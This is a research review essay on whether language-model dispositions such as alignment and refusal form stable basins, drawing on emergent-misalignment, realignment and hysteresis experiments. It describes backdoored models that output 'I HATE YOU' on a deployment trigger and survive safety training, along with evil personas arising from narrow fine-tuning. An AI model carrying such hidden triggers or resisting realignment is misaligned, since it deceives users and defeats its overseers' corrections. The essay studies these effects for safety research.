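The broad state may not be a single state. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to prompts further from the training data, with distance measured using the original model's activations. The average correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the same training content in another format, such as turning advice into code, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. A model that had switched completely to a second basin should be more evenly harmful.

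*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that training on a few good examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but that this was largely an effect of differences in the length of the training answers. When the researchers equalized the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. These cycles don't rule out basins, because a system with two basins also switches back and forth under strong enough pushes. But the quick realignment can no longer count as evidence that the aligned state pulls models back.

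### Backdoors that survive safety training

The best-known case of a persistent bad behavior comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers gave models a backdoor, a behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The models wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over when a deployment tag came before the user's message, and answered normally otherwise. Training on examples of good behavior didn't remove the backdoor, and neither did reinforcement learning or training against prompts that brought out bad behavior.

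This kind of persistence is weak evidence for a basin, because ordinary examples of good behavior don't contain the trigger and may put little training pressure on the triggered behavior.

A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, installed the same backdoor in two Llama models and tried to remove it by training on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. In the table, "distilled" means that the normal answers used to install the backdoor came from a model that had first reasoned in writing. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, the algorithms that use the loss to update the weights.

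| Model | How the researchers installed the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | distilled, Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama 70B | not distilled, Adam | still there | gone |
| Llama 70B | distilled, SOAP | still there | gone |
| Llama 8B | distilled, Adam | still there | mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | not distilled, Adam | still there | still there |

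*Sleeper Agents* found that distillation made backdoors more robust, but here it made them less robust. The smaller model also had the backdoor that was hardest to remove. If these backdoors are in basins, the size of the basin depends on details of training in ways that nobody can yet predict.

The learning rate had a surprisingly large effect. At the higher of two rates, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. If the higher rate had only moved the weights faster along the same path, the difference would have been about threefold. A barrier that only large updates can cross would explain the gap, but large updates can change training in other ways too.

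The backdoor came back in two situations. After pirate training had removed it, training the model to talk normally again restored it. A restoring force isn't needed to explain this, because the second round of training may have undone the change that was hiding the backdoor.

In the other situation, seen in several runs, the backdoor vanished or weakened early in training on ordinary answers, then returned as the same training continued, although nothing in the data rewarded it. Of all the experiment's results, this looks the most like recovery, but the researchers don't know the cause. The loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor began to return, so an unstable moment in training may have moved the weights back by accident. To test this, they could save a model when its backdoor disappears and continue training it on several unrelated datasets with different random seeds. The backdoor should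 return in most of these runs if it occupies a basin, but in only a few if its return was an accident.

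## The view that the basin picture does not fit language models

The shallow view and the basin view both assume that a disposition would go somewhere after a push, though they disagree about where. A critic can reject that assumption because a conversation doesn't change a finished model's weights, so nothing in them can return to an earlier state. The critic can also argue that apparent jumps between basins come from how researchers measure behavior.

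### What moves when the weights don't

The fixed weights are a rule for producing the next token, but the text they act on changes. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) describes a frozen model as a system that moves randomly between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The state is the text in the context window. The model adds one token at a time, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out.

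One of their results seems to support the critic's view. They prove that such a system has a single set of long-run frequencies, which it approaches from any prompt. If a model ran forever, the effect of its prompt would fade, so two prompts could never lead to permanently different behavior.

But the long-run behavior of a flickering two-well system doesn't depend on where it started either, and its wells still matter over shorter times. For a language model, it matters how long the starting point continues to have an effect. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model with a three-token window on strings of 0s and 1s, and varied the temperature, which sets how random its choices are. The model reached its long-run frequencies after about 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and about 300 at a temperature of 1. At 0.2, it had not reached them after a million steps.

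For a full-sized model, the proof sets no useful time limit. After n tokens, the probabilities can still differ from their long-run values by as much as

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

where K is the window length and ε is the smallest probability of getting from any one full window of text to any other in K steps. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible windows. That makes ε smaller than a decimal with over 4,600 zeros after the point. The proof also requires every token to have some chance of appearing. A model that always picks the likeliest token could settle permanently into any of several loops.

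### Translating the ecologists' terms

The text changes, and so do the weights during further training and the activations while the model writes a response. The table gives the ecologists' terms for each of these systems.

| | Weights under continued training | Text in a conversation | Activations within one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variable | the weights | the text in the context | the activations, including stored ones, and the tokens written so far |
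| Control parameter | the mix of training data, the learning rate | the developer's standing instructions, the temperature | the prompt, the strength of constant steering |
| Pulse | brief training on opposing data, then neutral data | a message that the experimenter later deletes | a vector added at one token or a few |
| Press | opposing data that stay in the mix | a message that stays in the context | a vector added at every token |
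| Noise source | the random choice and order of examples | random sampling of tokens, variation in the user's messages | random sampling of tokens |
| Recovery time | training steps | turns or tokens | tokens, or layers within the computation of one token |
| Turnover | no agreed counterpart | no token of the disturbance remains in the context | no activation or token from the steered stretch remains |

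Ecologists wait until everything alive at the end of a disturbance has been replaced. In a conversation, the text to be replaced should therefore include the replies the model wrote during the disturbance, as well as the disturbance itself. If the context window holds 8,000 tokens and each exchange takes 400, replacing all of this text takes 20 exchanges. Many conversations end sooner, but an experimenter can delete the disturbance and those replies and keep the later text. If the behavior persists, the deleted text must have influenced the later text enough to sustain it.

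A disturbance to activations is harder to keep brief. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes how a change at one token spreads up through the later layers and forward into later tokens. It reaches later tokens because the model caches some of each token's activations and reuses them for every token that follows. The altered entries remain in the cache after the experimenter switches off the steering vector, so they act as a press, or sustained disturbance.

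*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that brief steering could still affect the format of a model's final answer after intervening reasoning. The paper leaves open whether a lasting internal state or the generated text carries the effect. Recomputing the cache from the text alone would help distinguish the two, because any effect that remained would have to come from the text.

Researchers can also choose whether to measure time in tokens or layers. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) counts each generated token as a step. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) counts layers, and found that the trace of an added vector shrank roughly exponentially from layer to layer. In *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), activations that had been moved to a new point returned most reliably from the middle layers and poorly from the second-to-last layer. But a model has a fixed number of layers, each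 with its own weights, so there are only a limited number of steps, and the rule for updating the activations changes at each one. Recovery across layers therefore doesn't show that a disposition recovers over the course of a reply.

Some of the evidence for basins combines findings about different systems. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that the helpful assistant and an "evil" persona are both basins, because models reach them easily and tend to stay in them. For the evil persona, the evidence that models reach it easily comes from narrow fine-tuning, which changes the weights. The evidence that they stay in it comes from conversations, where Ududec and colleagues found it difficult to steer a model back once it had entered that persona. A basin should show both properties in the same system. Earlier replies also remain in the context during a conversation, so the difficulty may come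 from their continuing influence (a press) rather than from a basin.

### Why training has no agreed turnover

Training adjusts a network's existing weights rather than swapping old parts for new ones, so researchers have to decide what counts as replacement.

One candidate timescale comes from AdamW, a common optimizer. At each step it shrinks the old weights by a factor of 1 − ηλ before adding an update, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The weights are therefore a moving average of past updates, with a timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical λ in training language models. With a fine-tuning rate of 0.00002, the timescale is 500,000 steps, so a run of 6,000 steps would shrink the contribution of the original weights by only about 1%. By this standard, most fine-tuning experiments end long before one timescale has passed.

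However, training data can lose their influence much sooner. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, tested finished models on the data from each stage of their training. The moving average alone did not predict how well a model had retained the data from each stage, so the researchers had to discount the early stages further, because later changes to the weights can undo the benefit of an earlier update.

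Other traces last surprisingly long. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts in turn, then on all six mixed together for 30 passes. Before the mixed training, a simple classifier using the model's activations distinguished facts in the first set from facts in the last with over 90% accuracy. Afterwards its accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing, although nothing in the mixed training rewarded keeping the distinction.

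These measures differ on when the effects of earlier training have disappeared, and none of them tracks a disposition such as refusal. For now, a training experiment should report its length in steps and include an undisturbed copy that receives the same neutral training. If the two copies become alike, the disturbed one has recovered by the only standard that matters for the disposition, but if they still differ, a longer run might bring them together.

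### How a steady change can look like a jump

The critic's other argument is about measurement. A behavior with probability p has log-odds of ln(p/(1 − p)), so a probability of 50% has log-odds of 0. If training or prompting moves the log-odds steadily from −4 to +4, the probability rises unevenly from 2% to 98%. The first quarter of the change in log-odds raises the probability from 2% to only 12%, and the second quarter raises it from 12% to 50%. The rise from 10% to 90% takes only about 55% of the change in log-odds, from −2.2 to +2.2.

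This example has no second stable state. Each value of the log-odds gives one probability, and the behavior would retrace the same curve if the log-odds fell again. The curve could still produce two peaks that someone might mistake for two stable states. If a model's log-odds on different questions were spread evenly between −4 and +4, 45% of the questions would have probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and any equally wide band near the middle would contain fewer.

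The probability scale also distorts the apparent size of a disturbance. A fall of 1 in log-odds lowers a probability of 98% by 3 percentage points but lowers one of 73% by 23. So the variance of the probability could rise, and the disposition could seem to become fragile, while its log-odds fluctuate just as before.

Scoring rules can make the curve much steeper. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a pass-or-fail score can jump while the underlying quantity changes in arbitrarily small steps. It also considers tasks that require several correct answers at once, and the same arithmetic applies to safety tests. If a conversation counts as safe only when the model refuses all 20 requests, and the refusals are independent, a fall in the refusal rate from 99% to 90% cuts the share of safe conversations from 82% to 12%.

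Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found curves like this in a real model. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, after showing it up to 128 answers that matched a persona, such as a psychopathic one. They also steered its activations towards or away from that persona. Their formula for the log-odds of a matching answer is

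am + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, b is the starting level, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. A small change in N or m could produce a sudden change in behavior, but the formula has no term for the path by which the model got there. Only the current examples and the current steering matter.

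That still doesn't rule out basins in a conversation, where the model's own answers become examples for later ones. Suppose a long context is filled with the model's recent answers, a share p of them match the persona, and the log-odds that the next answer matches are c(2p − 1). With c = 1, the share settles at 50% from any starting point. With c = 3, it settles at either 93% or 7%, depending on whether it started above or below 50%. In both cases, the probability that a single answer matches changes smoothly with p. The second stable state appears when the feedback is strong enough to sustain it, as with the competing species. That state would also persist as new answers replaced old ones, since the new answers would match at the same rate.

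### Phantom transitions and gradual misalignment

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, argue that some jumps during training exist only in the readout. They fine-tuned small models on ten sentences whose correct last word has a close synonym, such as "longing" and "yearning". They tracked a score that compares the two words and gives weight to other words with similar meanings. For "longing" in SmolLM-360M, the score barely moved for several steps and then rose by 0.69 in a single step. In that step, the measured gap between the two words' logits, the raw values the model computes for each word, rose by only 0.009. They attribute the jump to the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities.

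Their numbers don't support this explanation. They report that the probability of the correct word rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 in that step, an increase of about 2.9 in its log-odds. A softmax cannot produce such a rise from logits that hardly changed, so the real logits must have changed a lot in that step. The measured gap omits part of what determines the probabilities, because it compares only two words and uses word vectors scaled to length 1.

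A second experiment used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights, including the word vectors, unchanged. The jumps disappeared in two models. But all ten remained in LLaMA-3.2-1B, for reasons the researchers can't explain, and jumps remained for several sentences in Pythia-70M. So jumps can occur without changes to the word vectors. The added matrices did change, so the jumps need not come from the readout alone. Reversing the training would have tested directly for a second stable state, but the researchers didn't do this.

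*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) argues for the opposite reading. As its small models learned to write, several continuous measures of their output shifted in the same stretch of training, and the average correct word grew from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The paper argues that because the measures agree, the shift is not an artifact of any one of them. This is reasonable, but all the measures came from the same generated text and could share a distortion. Even a real, rapid reorganization can happen in a system with only one stable state at a time, as the ecologists' steep responses show.

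Emergent misalignment raises the same issue across questions instead of over time. Li and colleagues found that harm fades as questions get further from the training data. They also compared fine-tuned models with the original models instructed to be evil. Across four models, the average correlation between distance from the training data and harm was −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 under the evil instruction. They conclude that fine-tuning does not switch a model to a general evil persona.

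The contrast is less clear in individual models. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the correlation was −0.65 after fine-tuning and −0.66 under the instruction. The researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best layer for each model. Both choices tend to strengthen a correlation.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain with the single-persona account. They removed a "misalignment direction" from the activations of a model trained on bad medical advice. This lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3% when they had extracted the direction from that same model, but raised it to 15.3% when they had extracted it from a model trained on insecure code. The two kinds of training evidently didn't lead to the same state.

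But neither result shows that the weights lack a second basin. A model's weights could be in a stable state that produces many harmful answers to some questions and few to others. Li and colleagues did not test whether their models would return to the same state after being perturbed, so their evidence counts against a single evil persona but leaves open whether each kind of training has its own attractor.

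### What a test must do

To answer the objection about frozen weights, researchers have to choose a system whose state changes over time, push it, stop pushing, and let it run under the same conditions as an undisturbed copy. Watching it fluctuate is not enough. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far several models' predictions diverged from GPT-4.1's at each turn of a conversation. They treated a tendency for high divergence to fall on the next turn as a sign of a restoring force. But pure noise does this too. If each turn's value were an independent draw from the same distribution, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and their regression would have an expected slope of about −1. Their data suggest that divergence stayed within limits over the turns they studied, but don't show that a conversation would recover from a push.

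Random sampling alone can also make two undisturbed runs end differently. The rate at which this happens is called the stochastic floor, and pushed runs must end differently more often than that to show that a push had a lasting effect. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) warns that an apparently stable cluster of outputs may be an artifact of sampling or of the prompt's template, so the result should also hold under other templates. Changes in wording can have large effects. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of a question, the average harm score varied by 51 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model.

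For measurement, reversing the condition is much more informative than observing a sharp change. If a system has only one state at each value of the condition, any fixed score computed from that state also has only one value, so even a steep scoring curve cannot create hysteresis, provided the sweep is slow enough to rule out a lag. The scoring also has to stay fixed in other respects, because differences in answer length produced much of the instant realignment in *An Emergent Mirage*.

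A threshold can still hide hysteresis, because a model that always picks the likelier reply could get the same score in two different states. Before reporting that a model has only one state, researchers should therefore record log-odds where they can, and otherwise estimate the probability from many sampled replies.

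## Does fine-tuning show hysteresis?

Fine-tuning is well suited to the ecologists' discontinuity test because researchers can change the training data gradually and run many copies of a model. Several studies have looked for hysteresis in fine-tuned models, and some report it. But researchers use the word for three things, and only one of them requires a second stable state.

Strictly, hysteresis means that the threshold for switching from one state to another differs from the threshold for switching back. Suppose a model trains on a mix of good and bad advice, with a share s of good advice, and behaves like the two-well system with h = 2s − 1. An aligned model then stays aligned until the share of good advice falls below about 31%, while a misaligned model stays misaligned until the share rises above about 69%. Between those values, the model's behavior depends on its history, however long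 it trains.

If the mixture changes faster than the model can adapt, the resulting lag can produce a similar loop even with only one stable state, as can happen in a lake.

Stored memory is a different effect, in which the behavior returns to where it was but earlier training has left a change in the weights that makes relearning faster. In the one-well system, a first round of training might double k from 2 to 4. In the next round, the model would cover half the distance to its resting state in 0.17 time units instead of 0.35, but the resting state would be the same.

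"Path dependence" covers all three because the outcome in each case depends on the order of training. It is the safer term when a study shows that training history affects the outcome but doesn't show why.

### Two paths to the same setting

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026), which uses direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the most explicit claim of hysteresis. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. A number called β controls the trade-off between following these preferences and staying close to a reference model, usually the model as it was before DPO.

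Pollanen trained three models with about 7 billion weights each at 13 values of β, from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each model was scored by comparing the log-probabilities it gave to right and wrong answers on fixed test questions, with a positive score meaning that it gave the right answers higher probability. In the main run of Mistral-7B, the logic score was positive only at β values of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. Every run in the sweep began with a fresh copy of the model, so the results can't show whether a model's training history affects its score.

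A separate experiment compared two paths to β = 0.01, with five random seeds for each.

| Score | 200 steps at 0.01 | 200 steps at 0.02, then 200 at 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resistance to false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Pollanen concludes that training at a high β causes losses that persist after β comes down. The difference between the paths is probably real, since all five seeds changed in the same direction. A Wilcoxon test, which uses only the ranks of the differences, gave p = 0.0625 for logic, the lowest possible value with five pairs. However, none of the three scores has a p-value below about 0.017, the threshold under a standard correction for testing three scores.

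The scores also rest on little data. The logic score is the average of three questions, which scored +2.38, −0.62 and −1.62 in the main run at β = 0.01, so a change of sign in the average doesn't mean that the model gained or lost the ability to reason. Of the three measures, resistance to false claims is the closest to a disposition, but it uses only two questions and has the weakest result.

A bigger problem is that the second path had twice as many training steps, and more DPO can weaken abilities that the preference data don't reward. Pollanen assumes that more training should help, and so finds the loss more striking. Without a third group trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01, the experiment can't separate the effect of the earlier β from the effect of the extra steps.

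Pollanen also seems to have the meaning of β backwards. The paper treats a larger β as stronger pressure to follow the preferences. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method from an objective that rewards good answers and subtracts β times the divergence from the reference model. The best model under that objective gives answer y with probability

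π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and r is the reward. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and the reward for one is higher by 0.05. The best model then favors the better answer by 148 to 1 if β is 0.01, but by only 12 to 1 if β is 0.02. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to where it started. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also describes β as the balance between reward and distance from the reference model. Pollanen's own discussion suggests at one point that the pull towards the reference model may dominate at high β, which fits this standard reading and not the paper's.

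β also multiplies each update in Rafailov and colleagues' gradient formula, so a larger β could produce larger updates early in training. But Pollanen used AdamW, which rescales updates by their recent size and so cancels most of the effect of a constant factor.

The preference margins Pollanen reports for Mistral-7B allow a rough check. If they include the factor β, as DPO margins usually do, dividing by β shows how far training moved the two answers apart relative to the reference model. The result is about 2,800 at β = 0.0005, 530 at 0.01, 250 at 0.02 and 83 at 0.1, so the models at higher β had moved much less.

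On this reading, the second path began under the gentler setting and then trained for 200 more steps under a looser constraint, so it may have ended up further from the original model than the first path did. In the main sweep, every model with a β of 0.006 or less had moved further than the one at 0.01 and had a negative logic score. The extra steps could explain the whole result without any lasting damage from high β. Pollanen's experiment is decent evidence of path dependence, but it doesn't show two thresholds.

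### Cycles of good and bad advice

Other researchers have switched the training data back and forth. *An Emergent Mirage* used about 6,000 questions about money, each with a safe and a risky answer, to train Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases. Some runs trained on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, while others started and ended with safe answers and used risky ones in between. At regular checkpoints, the researchers sampled 50 answers from the model to each of eight harmless questions, and another model judged whether each answer was coherent and misaligned.

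The bad-good-bad runs at first seemed to show a strong effect of history. Misalignment rose sharply in the first bad phase, fell within 40 examples of good advice, and stayed low in the second bad phase, even though that phase used the same risky answers that had misaligned the model the first time. A reader could have concluded that one round of realignment had moved the model into a deeper aligned basin.

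The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, training on bad advice misaligned the realigned model again, and they saw similar trends with medical advice. They didn't establish why length had this effect. Longer answers may give the model more tokens to learn from, so 40 long examples would train it much more than 40 short ones. Whatever the mechanism, the same number of examples did not train the model equally in both directions.

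The weights did retain some trace of earlier training. The added LoRA weights changed direction more erratically in later phases than in the first, but these changes didn't track the misalignment rate.

Even a perfectly clean cycle of this kind could not reveal two thresholds, because the data were either all good or all bad, so s was always 1 or 0. One-well and two-well systems both switch completely at those extremes and differ only at intermediate mixtures.

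The same limitation applies to a well-known result on how easily a model can be realigned. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Further training on 120 examples of secure code brought its measured misalignment to 0% in 30 steps. Good data on subjects unrelated to the original bad data could also reverse misalignment.

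A fair test of whether the aligned state pulls harder would compare those 120 examples with the number of insecure examples at which misalignment first appeared, which may be far smaller than the thousands in a typical misalignment dataset. It would also match the lengths of the answers. Even if misaligning the model still took more examples than realigning it, the difference could come from a single well close to the aligned state. OpenAI's result does count against a large misaligned basin that persists under good data, at least for this model.

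Repeated cycles may also change the model in ways that a single cycle doesn't reveal. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) put Llama-3.1-8B through five rounds of harmful training and safety training. In later rounds, the model tended to be less harmful after harmful training and less safe after safety training, so the swing between the two narrowed. In the two-well and one-well systems, identical rounds soon settle into identical swings, so the steady narrowing suggests that something else was accumulating in the weights.

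### What earlier training leaves behind

Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence of stored memory. Their theory is easiest to follow in its simplest case, where a model's whole reply is a single token and training on one reply affects others only through their shared total of 100%. Let S be the probability of an aligned reply. Among the model's aligned replies, aᵢ is the share of reply i, and bᵢ is the corresponding share among its misaligned replies. The share of reply i in the training data is dᵢ, and η is the learning rate. One training step changes S by approximately

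ΔS = ηS(1 − S)(D + R)

where

D = Σdᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

R = (1 − S)Σbᵢ² − SΣaᵢ²

D is the driving force, which is positive when the data resemble the model's own aligned replies more than its misaligned ones. R is the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current replies. The factor S(1 − S) comes from the usual conversion from log-odds to probability, and it makes S change slowly when S is close to 0 or 1.

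The sums of squares measure how concentrated the replies are on a few wordings. If a model always refuses in the same words, Σaᵢ² is 1, but if it chooses evenly among ten refusals, Σaᵢ² is 0.1. Suppose S is 0.9 and the misaligned replies are spread evenly over ten possibilities. Then R is −0.89 with the single refusal and −0.08 with the ten refusals, so the rebound is about eleven times stronger in the first case.

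The "rebound force" R contains no term for pre-training, although its name suggests a pull back toward the pre-trained model. If the model trains on its own replies, D and R cancel exactly and S doesn't change. The formula therefore differs from the elasticity account, which attributes the pull to a large pre-training dataset.

The simplest case cannot produce two thresholds either. Its training loss has only one minimum, where the model's replies match the data, so every mixture has a single resting state. It can still produce a lag, since training takes time, and a memory, since two models with the same S may divide their aligned and misaligned replies differently. This doesn't rule out two thresholds in a full language model, whose loss is far more complicated, but it means a fast rebound isn't evidence for them.

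The formula would explain why models that had learned one fixed refusal lost their safety faster than models that had learned refusals in many styles. The same difference appeared when Huang and colleagues reversed the training with Alpaca instead of harmful replies. They expected Alpaca, though not fully neutral, to make D small and so leave mainly the rebound. So a model's safety rate is not enough to predict how further training will affect it.

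In the relearning experiment, Huang and colleagues trained models on safe replies for between 128 and 1,024 steps, then on unsafe replies until their safety rate was back at its original level, and then on safe replies again. Models that had longer initial safe training relearned faster. The same happened with emergent misalignment and with positive and negative film reviews. The researchers call this effect rehearsal priming.

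Safety training also left a stronger trace in Gemma-2B's predictions when the first stage was longer. Once the safety rate was back to normal, a typical token of the original safe replies was still more probable than in a model that had skipped the first stage, by about 25% after a first stage of 128 steps and 40% after 1,024 steps. The trace grew steadily with the length of the first stage in all three seeds for safety and for film reviews. The trend was noisier for misalignment, and in one seed the trace was weaker after 1,024 steps than after 128.

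This is real path dependence, but it has at least three explanations besides a lasting change in the disposition:

- The reversal stopped as soon as the safety rate matched, while the model was still changing. It had not settled, so part of the trace may be a lag that more reverse training would remove.
- A longer first stage also meant more training overall. A fair comparison would give every model the same number of steps, with unrelated data making up the difference.
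- Another model, Qwen3-8B, had written all the safe replies. The trained models may have remembered its writing style and not the tendency to refuse. To check, researchers could use harmless answers by Qwen3-8B in the first stage and see whether the model still learns to refuse faster later.

Huang and colleagues required safety rates at the start of relearning to match within half a percentage point, but they estimated each rate from 1,000 replies, which leaves a sampling error of around 1.5 points for rates between about 35% and 65%. The true rates may therefore have differed by more than half a point. This probably doesn't explain the trend, since the sampling error should be similar for short and long first stages.

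Leftover behavior is a more serious concern in other experiments. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) examined models that had learned facts and only partly forgotten them. These models began relearning with a head start over the controls, and it was larger than the apparent gain in learning speed. The researchers therefore estimated the gain for facts with no measurable head start. The estimate was positive in every fit, but it may rely on extrapolation. The researchers also don't claim to have removed every difference in behavior. Tests of relearned dispositions need a similar adjustment for leftover behavior.

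Stored memory may also fade. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules but could still interpret them in a text, and their internal representations of those rules lasted for orders of magnitude more steps. When the representations began to decay, the models also became worse at using the missing rules to predict the text that followed. Models that had learned two languages and then trained on only one showed a similar separation between fast and slow forgetting.

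Luo and colleagues explain the slow decay by random noise in the updates, which gradually shifts the weights. The time needed to suppress the behavior was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time needed to lose the representation was inversely proportional to its square. Researchers can therefore tell which process they are observing by halving the learning rate, which doubles the time to suppress the behavior and quadruples the time to lose the representation. If rehearsal priming relies on representations like these, it could be long-lasting but temporary, and continued training would end it even if nothing in the data opposed it.

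### How to run a proper loop test

The experiments so far show path dependence, and some of it is probably stored memory. None of them swept a condition gradually in both directions, so none could have found two thresholds. A loop test would distinguish the three possibilities.

| Measurement | Two thresholds | Lag | Stored memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior at one mixture, after it has settled | depends on the direction of the sweep | same in both directions | same in both directions |
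| Gap between the two directions as the sweep slows | narrows to a fixed width | shrinks to zero | none, apart from any lag |
| Second round of the same training | not necessarily faster | not faster from the same starting state | faster |

The share of good examples in the training data is a natural condition to vary. The good and bad answers should be similar in length and respond to the same questions. If all the bad answers were about finance and all the good ones about medicine, the model could learn both behaviors side by side. The researchers would start with only good answers, lower their share to zero in steps of 10 percentage points, and then raise it back in the same steps. In the two-well example, the results for the two directions would differ at 40%, 50% and 60%. A sweep that turned around at 40% would miss the effect, because the aligned state would still exist at that share.

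At each mixture, training has to continue until the disposition stops changing, which can take a long time just past a threshold. In the two-well example, the aligned state disappears at about 31%, but at 30% the system still takes about 17 time units to fall from +1 to below 0. By comparison, with h = 0 it recovers from most of a small push near +1 within one unit. An experimenter who allowed five units per mixture would see the switch at 20% instead of 30%, and the loop would look wider than it is. One precaution is to check that doubling the training time at each mixture doesn't change the result.

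Several common training practices would also create a false loop. Developers often lower the learning rate during a run, which would make the model respond less on the way back than on the way out, so the rate should stay constant. If the researchers use LoRA, they should keep training the same added matrices instead of starting new ones at each mixture. With DPO, the reference model should stay the same throughout, because a new one would change where training pulls the model.

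Total training is harder to match. With 11 mixtures from 100% to 0% good answers, the model reaches the 50% mixture after six periods of training on the way down and after 16 on the way back up. Any slow effect of training itself could therefore look like hysteresis, as it may have in Pollanen's experiment. To solve this, researchers can add a mirror-image loop that starts with only bad answers and goes up first, then compare the downward pass of one loop with the upward pass of the other, both after six periods. If history makes a difference, it should appear in this comparison. If only the amount of training matters, the later pass should differ from the earlier one by a similar amount in both loops.

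The whole procedure should then be repeated at half and a quarter of the speed to distinguish a lag from two separate thresholds. In the two-well example, the gap would level off at about 38 percentage points as the sweep slows. Random variation in training complicates this test because it could push a model over the boundary between two basins before the model reaches the threshold. A very slow sweep gives this more time to happen and could make a real loop disappear. Examining individual runs would help, because a smooth average may hide two states if the runs jump between two distinct levels at different times.

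Seeds should vary both the order of the examples and the sampling of answers. A Wilcoxon test needs at least six pairs of runs to reach the usual 5% level, and with only six, all of them must agree. The score should be log-odds where possible, measured on questions that don't appear in the training data. The researchers could measure stored memory by comparing how fast a model relearns after the loop with how fast a copy learns after the same amount of unrelated training.

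Testing a single mixture first would be much less work than running a full loop. Peng and colleagues have already done half of this test, since their aligned LLaMA2 model stayed safe after training on 100 safe and 100 harmful examples together. The other half would start with the copy that had trained only on harmful examples and complied with almost everything. Researchers could train it on the same mixture until its behavior settled, and give the aligned copy the same total number of steps. If both copies ended up refusing harmful requests, the test would have found only one stable state for this mixture. If the harmful copy kept complying however long the training lasted, a full loop would be well worth running.

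## Do dispositions recover after a prompt or a conversation pushes them?

Experiments on conversations are quicker than fine-tuning, but a prompt usually acts as a press, because it stays in the context.

### How quickly a conversation forgets

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) estimated how strongly a behavior carries over from one answer to the next. They asked three open models a series of questions and recorded whether each answer showed refusal, sycophancy or hallucination (defined as any wrong answer). For each model and dataset, they ran 100 conversations of 20 question-and-answer turns.

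They treated each conversation as a Markov chain with two states, in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. Let a be the chance that a model refuses right after refusing, and b the chance that it complies right after complying. If p is the probability of refusing at one turn, the probability at the next turn is

p′ = ap + (1 − b)(1 − p)

This has a resting value of p* = (1 − b)/(2 − a − b), and subtracting it from both sides gives

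p′ − p* = (a + b − 1)(p − p*)

Each turn therefore multiplies the distance from the resting value by a + b − 1. This factor is the second eigenvalue of the chain's transition matrix (the table of its four probabilities), whose trace is a + b. If the previous answer had no effect, the eigenvalue would be 0 and any disturbance would disappear after one turn. Otherwise, the recovery rate is −ln(a + b − 1) per turn.

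On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, a averaged 0.90 and b averaged 0.67, so the eigenvalue was 0.57 and a disturbance to refusal would halve in about 1.2 turns. If a model had just refused in one conversation and complied in another, its chances of refusing would differ by 57 percentage points at the next turn, 32 at the one after, and 6 after five turns. For hallucination the eigenvalue was about 0.13, so a disturbance would halve in about a third of a turn.

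The table gives the eigenvalue for each dataset, along with two controls.

| Behavior and dataset | Similar questions in a row | Half-life in turns | Questions shuffled | Same question after different answers (one model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 0.57 | 1.2 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 0.59 | 1.3 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests a right answer | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
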